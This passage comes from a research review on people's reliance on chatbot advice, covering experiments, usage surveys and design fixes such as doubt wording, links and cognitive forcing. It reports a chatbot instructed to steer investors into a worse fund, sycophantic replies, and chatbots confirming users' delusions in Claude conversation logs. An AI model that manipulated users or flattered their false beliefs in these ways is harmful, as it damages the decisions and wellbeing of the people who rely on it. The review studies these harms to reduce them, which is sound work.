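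Financial literacy may not be enough protection either. People who had invested at least 67 units tended to be more financially literate. Without advice, 88% of them chose Fund B, the better fund for them, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The 88% may overstate how well they understood the fees, because most people who had invested less also chose Fund B, which was wrong for them. Many in both groups may simply have looked for the lower percentage fee.

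The conversations were short, most often with a single message from the investor, so long dialogue can't explain the chatbot's influence. GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts without being told who had written them. It rated the chatbot's advice as more persuasive than the human advice, and these ratings accounted for much of the difference in success. A model may give higher ratings to its own text, but using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the rater gave similar results.

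Greubel and colleagues measured what people chose and whether it was right, but they asked about satisfaction rather than trust. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with the chatbot that had no stated owner averaged 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. People apparently sensed some difference, yet most of those it steered towards the worse fund took its advice, and on average they were fairly satisfied with the chatbot. The researchers ran the no-advice, chatbot and human-adviser groups on different days, so the participants may have differed between groups, although adjusting for their characteristics barely changed the results.

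### People who would rather ask a human

Some people say they don't want financial advice from a machine. Musso and Kappes (2023) ran two experiments to test whether this preference affects people's behavior. They asked 138 people in one experiment and 578 in the other which kind of adviser they preferred. Participants then played an investment game for money, with 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second, and received advice from either an AI or a person.

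In November 2026, the news agency pressetext reported in *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* that new research at the same university, now called City St George's, University of London, had found that an aversion to AI did not reduce its influence on people's decisions. People's stated preferences therefore gave little indication of how much they relied on the AI. The finding does not show whether those who disliked AI would have earned more by ignoring it.

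Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports an even larger gap between preference and behaviour in three experiments with 1,176 people and real payments. Participants who received investment recommendations from ChatGPT followed them more often, and were more satisfied with them, than those who received a financial professional's. But when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle suggests that people were unsure how good the AI would be until they saw its advice.

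Reluctance can also affect how people decide without changing what they decide. In an experiment from *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with it as often. Measuring only how often they agreed would have missed this possible sign of distrust.

### Where the benefit was lost

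Advice can improve a decision only if the adviser has the right answer, the person understands it and acts on it, and the action affects the result. The advice failed at different steps in different trials, and some trials did not measure enough to show where.

| Trial | Trust | Reliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | questionnaire | self-reported influence; answers compared with the chat | agreement with doctors |
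| Luettgau and colleagues | ratings of the conversation | self-report after 2–3 weeks | well-being |
| Maier and colleagues | questionnaire | change from first preference | donation, with no correct amount |
| Greubel and colleagues | satisfaction only | choice of the promoted fund | choice of the better fund |

In the medical trial, participants left much of the chatbot's good advice out of their final answers. Some may not have understood a suggestion, and others may have read it and rejected it. The trial does not show how often each happened, because participants did not record an answer before the chat or explain what they thought the chatbot had advised. Clearer wording would help someone who misunderstood, but someone who rejected a right answer needs a reason to believe it.

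In the donation experiment, people trusted the adviser but mostly kept their first preference. In the fund experiment, they followed wrong advice, a form of overreliance that more trust would have made worse.

People can also follow advice without any effect on the result researchers measure. This may have happened with the personal advice, and a pension experiment is a clearer example. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 employees in South Korea divide an imaginary pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, aggressive or conservative, without any conversation. Afterwards, 81% changed their portfolios, and nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway.

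The two recommendations led people to take different amounts of risk and to expect different returns, but made no detectable difference to the Sharpe ratio, the return a portfolio offers for each unit of risk. An aggressive pension suits a 30-year-old better than someone about to retire, so the advice could still have helped or harmed individuals in ways the ratio doesn't capture. Adding a short explanation did not detectably change how far people followed the recommendation, as in the moral dilemmas of Krügel and colleagues.

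The fund experiment also helps explain why the medical chatbots did not improve people's choices. When the fund chatbot promoted the better fund, it raised the share of good choices from 64% to 87%. It already had the amount each person had invested and each fund's charges, so its advice did not depend on how well people described their situation. It also recommended one of two named options, while the medical chatbots typically mentioned about two conditions, most of them irrelevant, and left people to choose. The fund chatbot was also instructed to persuade, which may account for part of the difference in results.

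## Surveys and records of everyday use

Chat logs and surveys, unlike most of the trials, cover people who ask about their own symptoms, savings and quarrels, often over months. But researchers did not assign these people to use a chatbot, so there is no comparison group. Researchers also usually don't know the right answers to the questions or what each person would have decided without advice.

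### What people ask and how they treat the answers

In about 6% of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, people ask what they should do in their own lives. This estimate comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which analysed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. Of these requests for guidance, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. According to ThePrint's report on the study, about four-fifths of the health and finance conversations were high-stakes.

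People seem to treat answers more carefully when more depends on them. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 Claude conversations, using data that Anthropic supplied. People used the output unmodified in 21% of the conversations with the lowest stakes and 13% of those with the highest. The high-stakes conversations were also nearly twice as long (12.4 turns against 6.5). This is evidence against the idea that people just copy what a chatbot gives them, and it is consistent with the maze experiment, in which overreliance fell when right answers paid more.

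But people can modify an answer without checking it. Someone who has a chatbot rewrite a letter to their landlord in a friendlier tone may leave a false legal claim in it. High-stakes questions may also come from different people, such as lawyers rather than students, so the figures don't show that anyone becomes more careful as the stakes rise. The labels are uncertain too. A language model assigned them, and Shao and colleagues refined its instructions until it matched their own labels on ten test conversations per category, but they don't report how well it did on new ones.

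Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for users checking chatbots' claims in two collections of conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. They found 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim and the user replied to it. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

Whether questioning 28.7% of answers is too little depends on which ones people questioned. If 10% of the answers were wrong, people could have caught every error, or missed about 71% of the errors if they chose which answers to question at random. Biswas and Lin had no record of which answers were right. They also couldn't see whether anyone checked an answer on another website, and they left out answers that got no reply. That excludes the last answer in a conversation, which may often be the one the person acts on.

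The chatbots seldom made their answers easy to check. Software detected an appeal to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. About a third of the detected appeals were probably errors by the software, and some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. Even so, a user who wanted to see the evidence often had to ask the same chatbot for it.

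Questioning an AI's advice may not help much. In the guidance study, Anthropic found sycophantic replies in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. This may be because emotional subjects produce both more pushback and more flattery, but the figures are still a reason not to assume that users have successfully checked advice by objecting to it.

In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help than in writing. One likely reason is that code that doesn't run gives immediate feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed such feedback to notice a bad adviser.

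### Conversations that may weaken people's own judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of harmful reliance in chat logs. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic. The team analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values.

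A language model first removed conversations where this was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on three scales from "none" to "severe". The frequencies in the table come from an Anthropic summary.

| Risk | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
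| Borrowed moral judgements | The user says they trust only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each risk. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software. False beliefs usually arose because the chatbot agreed with something the user already suspected, and seldom because it invented a fact.

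These are rough estimates. The model's ratings were within one step of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four steps, and a mild case rated moderate would count as a match. The scales also measure something closer to reliance than to decision quality. A person who lets Claude write every message to a new partner would score high for delegated actions even if the relationship went well and they never regretted it.

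Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. People appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and to have acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). In some of the conversations in the second group, people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that it "wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, since most people who regret following advice have no reason to tell the chatbot.

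The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Similarly, people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated an affirming AI more highly than a critical one. The users who gave a thumbs up might have liked a more balanced reply just as much, so the ratings don't show that people prefer the harmful part.

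Ratings were below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values or taken on a moral judgement that wasn't theirs, but stayed above average when there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief. This contrast is partly a product of how the signs were defined, so it may not mean that people recognize bad actions afterwards but not false beliefs. The signs of a bad action often included expressions of regret, and people who express regret will tend to give a thumbs down. The signs of a false belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that will tend to give a thumbs up.

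To see whether training encourages such conversations, Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores possible replies during training, using 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Picking the replies it scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common, whereas using the raw ratings might have made them more common.

### What people report in surveys

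Surveys can reach people whose conversations researchers never see, and the best recent ones are about health in the United States. They include a Pew Research Center survey (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*), a poll by the health-policy organization KFF (2026), and a Gallup survey run with the health organization West Health (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*).

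| | Survey dates | Adults surveyed | Use AI for health | Opinion among users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | 3,488 | 34% | 47% find it very or extremely helpful, 5% unhelpful |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | 1,343 | 32% in the past year | 69% trust it a great deal or a fair amount |
| Raynes and Maese | October–December 2025 | over 5,500 | 25% | 33% trust it, 34% distrust it |

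(KFF's trust figure is for people who had used AI for physical health, and Gallup's is for people who had used it in the past 30 days.)

The surveys agree fairly well about use but seem to disagree about trust, probably largely because they offered different answer options. Gallup let people say that they neither trusted nor distrusted AI, and 33% did. If they had all chosen "a fair amount" instead, Gallup's total would have been 66%, close to KFF's. Answers were less favorable on accuracy. According to DHInsights, Pew found that 18% of users thought health information from AI was highly accurate, while 65% of people thought so of information from health professionals.

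People also act on advice they don't fully trust. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a health professional in the past 30 days, but only 4% strongly trusted it. At least ten of those 14 percentage points must therefore be people without strong trust. (Raynes and Maese project the 14% to 14 million adults. But 14% of the quarter of adults who use AI for health would be about nine million.)

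Skipping a visit may be a good or a bad decision, and people can't easily tell which. Among the AI users Gallup surveyed, 19% said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, though few patients could know that a test they never had was unnecessary. Of recent users, 11% said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, which leaves out anyone who received unsafe advice and didn't recognize it.

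KFF found that 58% of people who asked AI about physical health later saw a doctor or other professional, compared with 42% of those who asked about mental health. These figures are upper limits on the share who checked the advice with a professional, because many would have gone anyway. In a later poll, KFF (2026) found that 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell whether its information was true, compared with 51% of other adults. KFF suggests in its summary that such confidence may be why few people verify what they read, but it asked only social media users about verification.

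The evidence on money is much weaker. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com, a platform for professional services, sponsored the survey and may gain if people distrust chatbots. The figure also doesn't show how many people made money or how many would have lost as much without the advice.

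### Why people who use chatbots trust them more

In KFF's first poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. The same figures could arise even if using a chatbot never changed anyone's mind, so they don't show that use increases trust. KFF's percentages imply roughly the following numbers in a group of 100 adults.

| | Used AI for physical health | Did not use it |
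|---|---|---|
| Trust it | 20 | 13 |
| Do not trust it | 9 | 58 |

If everyone's trust was fixed beforehand, 20 of the 33 people who trusted AI chose to use it (61%), compared with nine of the 67 who didn't trust it (13%). Those rates are plausible. Kikuchi and colleagues found a similar gap in the use of chatbots for health, which was 60% among people who were more excited than concerned about AI and 21% among those who were more concerned. Trust probably leads people to try a chatbot, and those who find it unhelpful probably stop using it. A survey that asks each person only once can't distinguish these two processes from an effect of use on trust.

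Selection also affects what people report afterwards. A Canadian Medical Association survey found that people who followed health advice from AI were five times as likely to report harm as those who did not. But people who are seriously ill, or who can't get an appointment, have more reason to follow a chatbot's advice and are also more likely to get worse. And as Global News describes the question, people reported harm "as a result" of the advice, which those who ignored it could hardly report. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) nevertheless treats the difference as an effect of AI in its headline.

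The bias can also make chatbots look better than they are. Pew's users were more often graduates with high incomes, who tend to be healthier whatever advice they get. Adjusting for income and education would help, but it can't remove unmeasured differences, such as how worried a person was when they opened the chatbot.

These data therefore can't test whether conversation raises trust without improving decisions. That would require people who got the same advice in another form.

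### Connecting advice to what happened next

A better record would follow the same person from the advice to the decision and its outcome. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment in healthcare, does part of this by giving patients access to a chatbot and using their medical records. Of the chatbot users who answered a survey, 84% rated it very helpful. Yet the researchers detected no effect of access on whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests their doctor prescribed. Doctors' decisions did change, so the chatbot may have affected patients' care in other ways. Completing a prescribed test also isn't always the right decision.

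To test whether conversation improves decisions, researchers would need to ask people what they intended to do before showing them any advice. They could then randomly assign each person to a chatbot or to the same advice as plain text, and save what each person read. Later they would record what each person did, using pharmacy or bank records where possible, and how it turned out. For medical questions, doctors who didn't know which form of advice a patient had received could judge whether the decision was sound.

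Such a study would have to be large. By the usual rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sound decisions from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 people in each group. Detecting a rise in serious harm from 1% to 1.5% would take about 8,000 in each. Chatbot companies have enough users, but they would need people's consent to connect conversations with medical or financial records. Anthropic proposes a smaller step, interviewing people after they have received guidance from Claude. Interviews could show what people did with the advice, but not what they would have done without it.

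## Design changes meant to improve decisions

The easiest way to reduce overreliance is to make people follow an AI less, but then they also lose some of its right answers. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance on generative AI and lists several measures that reduce it, including expressions of doubt and explanations designed for checking. Whether they improve decisions also depends on what they do when the advice is right. For questions with two possible answers:

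gain in accuracy = (AI's error rate × fall in following wrong advice) − (AI's accuracy × fall in following right advice)

If the AI is right half the time, a design helps as long as it reduces people's acceptance of wrong advice more than their acceptance of right advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, acceptance of wrong advice has to fall by nine percentage points to offset each point lost in acceptance of right advice. A design that improves decisions in an experiment with an error-prone AI could therefore make them worse with a more accurate one.

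### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think about a decision before they can accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes a doctor pause before acting on a first impression. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

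Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The second row of the table is calculated from the first and third rows and the share of suggestions that were wrong, which was a quarter.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
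| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but it didn't improve decisions overall. Accuracy rose 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell about five when it was right, and the AI was right three times as often. If those effects held for other AIs, forcing would lower accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. The five-point loss could be due to chance, so this threshold is rough.

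Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and were slightly less keen to use them often. Neither of these two differences was significant overall, but both were among people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that these people also gained most from forcing. They did gain most at finding the best replacement, but when the AI was wrong about the ingredient, the other half of the participants improved almost as much (17 points against 21).

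Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested showing people only part of an AI's solution to tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network, so that they had to work out the rest. Partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but according to *AI Watchdog*, complete solutions worked better.

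In the loan experiment by He and colleagues and the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants also answered before seeing the advice, and many still gave up right answers after talking with the chatbot. Answering first may help people notice that they disagree with a chatbot, but it doesn't help them respond to its arguments.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make people think after seeing the AI's work. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for tasks such as summarizing a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in each plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

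According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. It did better than the what-if question (p = .008), but none of the groups differed significantly from the one that answered no questions. An analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks suggests that the question about assumptions made people less accurate. However, this analysis exactly reverses the raw ranking of the four groups, as well as which tasks people found harder. The statistical model may have been predicting mistakes instead of correct judgements, in which case the question did help, but the published results don't settle whether this happened.

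### Asking instead of telling

A chatbot can also phrase its explanation as a question. If a user asks whether 8,051 is prime, it could point out that 8,051 = 90² − 7² and ask what follows. A user who remembers how to factor a difference of squares would get (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97, and would know that 8,051 isn't prime without trusting the chatbot.

Having a chatbot ask the user questions helps only if the questions point toward the right answer. A chatbot that wrongly classifies 8,051 as prime might ask whether it is divisible by 3, 7, 11 or 13. The user would find that it isn't, and could become more confident that it is prime because they did the calculations themselves.

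*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that persuasive conversations corrected people's false beliefs at the time but didn't make people better at judging claims on their own. It therefore recommends that future systems use Socratic questioning, which the study didn't test.

There is a little more evidence on AI that argues both sides or deliberates with the user. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites earlier work in which deliberating with a language model helped people rely on it appropriately. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but both changes could be due to chance. The evaluative chatbot in the loan experiment made no significant difference.

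### Saying "I'm not sure"

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, collected in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the AI's answers were right. Some of the answers shown to one group began with a first-person phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems like", while another group saw an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems like".

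| | No AI | AI, no doubt expressed | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 48% | 40% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Intention to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

When the AI's advice included "I'm not sure", people followed wrong advice 15 percentage points less often and right advice no less often. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, but overall accuracy also rose significantly. The impersonal wording produced a smaller gain in accuracy, which was not significant. People without AI still did at least as well as any other group, which is unsurprising because the AI was right only half the time.

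The published averages imply that the expressions of doubt appeared on about half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. The expressions probably helped by prompting people to check. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't.

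Expressing doubt can also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the impersonal group, when the AI's answer was right, people answered correctly 95% of the time if it sounded certain and 83% of the time if it didn't. A chatbot that expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong should therefore do better than these versions.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Every published rate is a multiple of four, so each may come from as few as 25 responses. Even so, people clearly distinguish strong doubt from confidence, and a chatbot that sounds "pretty confident" about everything doesn't help them tell which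 answers to doubt.

### Confidence labels and percentages

People interpret AI confidence percentages differently, even though numbers seem more precise than words. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used AI. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

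The researchers then showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Depending on the group, it came with a confidence label or percentage, source icons, or nothing extra. People shown a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown a low-confidence one rated it at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount.

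When the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected trust, while correctness had a very large effect (about 1.9 standard deviations). This experiment measured opinions of a single screenshot, not decisions, so it can't show whether the labels would have stopped anyone from taking the wrong dose. People did make decisions in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, and adding a percentage to the AI's low-confidence suggestions made no significant difference.

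### Links and visible contradictions

A link gives people something to check, unlike a confidence figure. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a right or wrong AI answer, with or without an explanation and three links.

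| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers followed | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Accuracy if half the answers are right | 45% | 48% | 53% | 51% |

(The last row is calculated from the other two.)

Links without an explanation led people to follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = .002). Explanations led people to follow both right and wrong answers more often. People often followed wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

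Participants opened a link on only about a quarter of the questions that included links. Some said that links made an answer more credible, and links raised people's confidence even when the answer was wrong (from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7). The links probably reduced overreliance because the linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one could find evidence against a wrong answer. Links to invented or unreliable pages might raise confidence without reducing overreliance.

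People may also prefer to search for themselves. In the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot had instructions to always include links, but the linked pages made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. If people check answers when it is worth the effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, showing the relevant passage next to the answer should help more than linking to a long page.

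Explanations for wrong answers sometimes contradict themselves. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, one explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People did better on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations did, and the researchers hadn't planned which ones, so those three questions may have been easier. Better models probably contradict themselves less often, so an interface might have to compare several answers to find a contradiction.

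### Advice from several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether people decide better with more than one AI adviser. In the first part of their study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

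Three AIs were better than one for predicting income (74% versus 71% accuracy) and second dates (a median of 68% versus 64%), but the difference was not significant for predicting reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

Neither RAIR nor RSR changed significantly with the number of AIs, which gives little evidence that people became better at judging advice. The majority may just have been right more often than a single AI. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 78% of the time, and a majority of five is right 84% of the time. These AIs were trained on the same data, so their errors must have overlapped and the real advantage was probably smaller. The errors of popular chatbots may overlap too.

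Agreement among the AIs mattered more than their number. The table shows how often people advised by three AIs switched from their own answer to the majority's.

| Prediction | Majority right, all agree | Majority right, one dissents | Majority wrong, all agree | Majority wrong, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Second date | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

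When all three AIs agreed, people followed their advice much more often, whether it was right or wrong. When one AI disagreed, people followed both right and wrong advice less often. The two decreases were similar for the income task, but in the other two tasks the decrease was larger for wrong advice. The researchers didn't control when the AIs disagreed, so harder cases may explain some of these differences.

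Agreement among AIs is still useful evidence, because a unanimous panel is more likely to be right. With five AIs, people's final answers were more accurate than their first ones when four AIs agreed, but not when the panel split three to two. Such splits also made people less confident on two of the three tasks, and may be why five AIs did no better than three.

Tsuchiya and Baba describe part of the panel's influence as pressure to conform, and some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority. But feeling pressured was significantly linked to switching answers in only one of the nine groups, which could easily happen by chance. Following several AIs that agree can also be a sensible use of the evidence. In a second experiment, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy.

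### When people prefer the worse version

A design that improves decisions may be less popular. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, having the AI say "I'm not sure" gave the largest gain in accuracy but made people less inclined to use the system. One participant called the AI "very non-committal". In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues reported that people found the what-if question more helpful, although the group that answered it had the highest rate of overreliance.

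Some companies choose between versions of a chatbot by comparing user ratings. A company that tested the two versions of the medical AI this way would probably have kept the one that never expressed doubt, and its users would have been right nine percentage points less often.

Improving decisions doesn't always make a product less popular. Links reduced overreliance and made people rate answers as better justified. Expressing doubt impersonally didn't reduce people's intention to use the AI, though its benefit is uncertain. A company could also collect ratings after people learn how the advice turned out. Trust depended far more on correctness after Warren, Eser and colleagues revealed the right answer, so later ratings should depend more on accuracy. Collecting them would be practical for code or travel bookings, but much less so for advice about careers or relationships.

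### Improving the adviser instead

Companies should arguably concentrate on making the AI right more often. The quiz by Yazan and colleagues supports this, as a right answer from the chatbot multiplied people's odds of answering correctly by about eight.

The next table makes a rough comparison by applying the medical experiment's accuracy rates for right and wrong advice to better AIs. This assumes that people would respond to both kinds of advice as they did in the experiment.

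| AI's accuracy | No doubt expressed | "I'm not sure" | Gain from the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 69% | 8 points |
| 65% | 69% | 75% | 6 points |
| 90% | 83% | 86% | 3 points |

Having the AI express doubt helps about as much as raising its accuracy from 50% to 65%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% helps far more, and leaves less room for wording to help. For everyday factual questions, better models have probably already helped more than any interface change could. Forcing people to stop and think about every answer from a very accurate AI would probably waste their time and might make them less accurate. Buçinca and colleagues suggest adapting the strongest forcing designs to the situation instead of using them everywhere, which would require some way to tell when the AI is likely to be wrong.

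A more accurate model won't improve decisions if the chatbot is instructed to give bad advice. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the model behind the chatbot could nearly always identify the better fund, but the chatbot still promoted the worse one when instructed to. A better model might promote it even more persuasively. Cognitive forcing could give people a chance to think before they accept such advice, but *AI Watchdog* found no tests of it against manipulation in a longer conversation with an AI.
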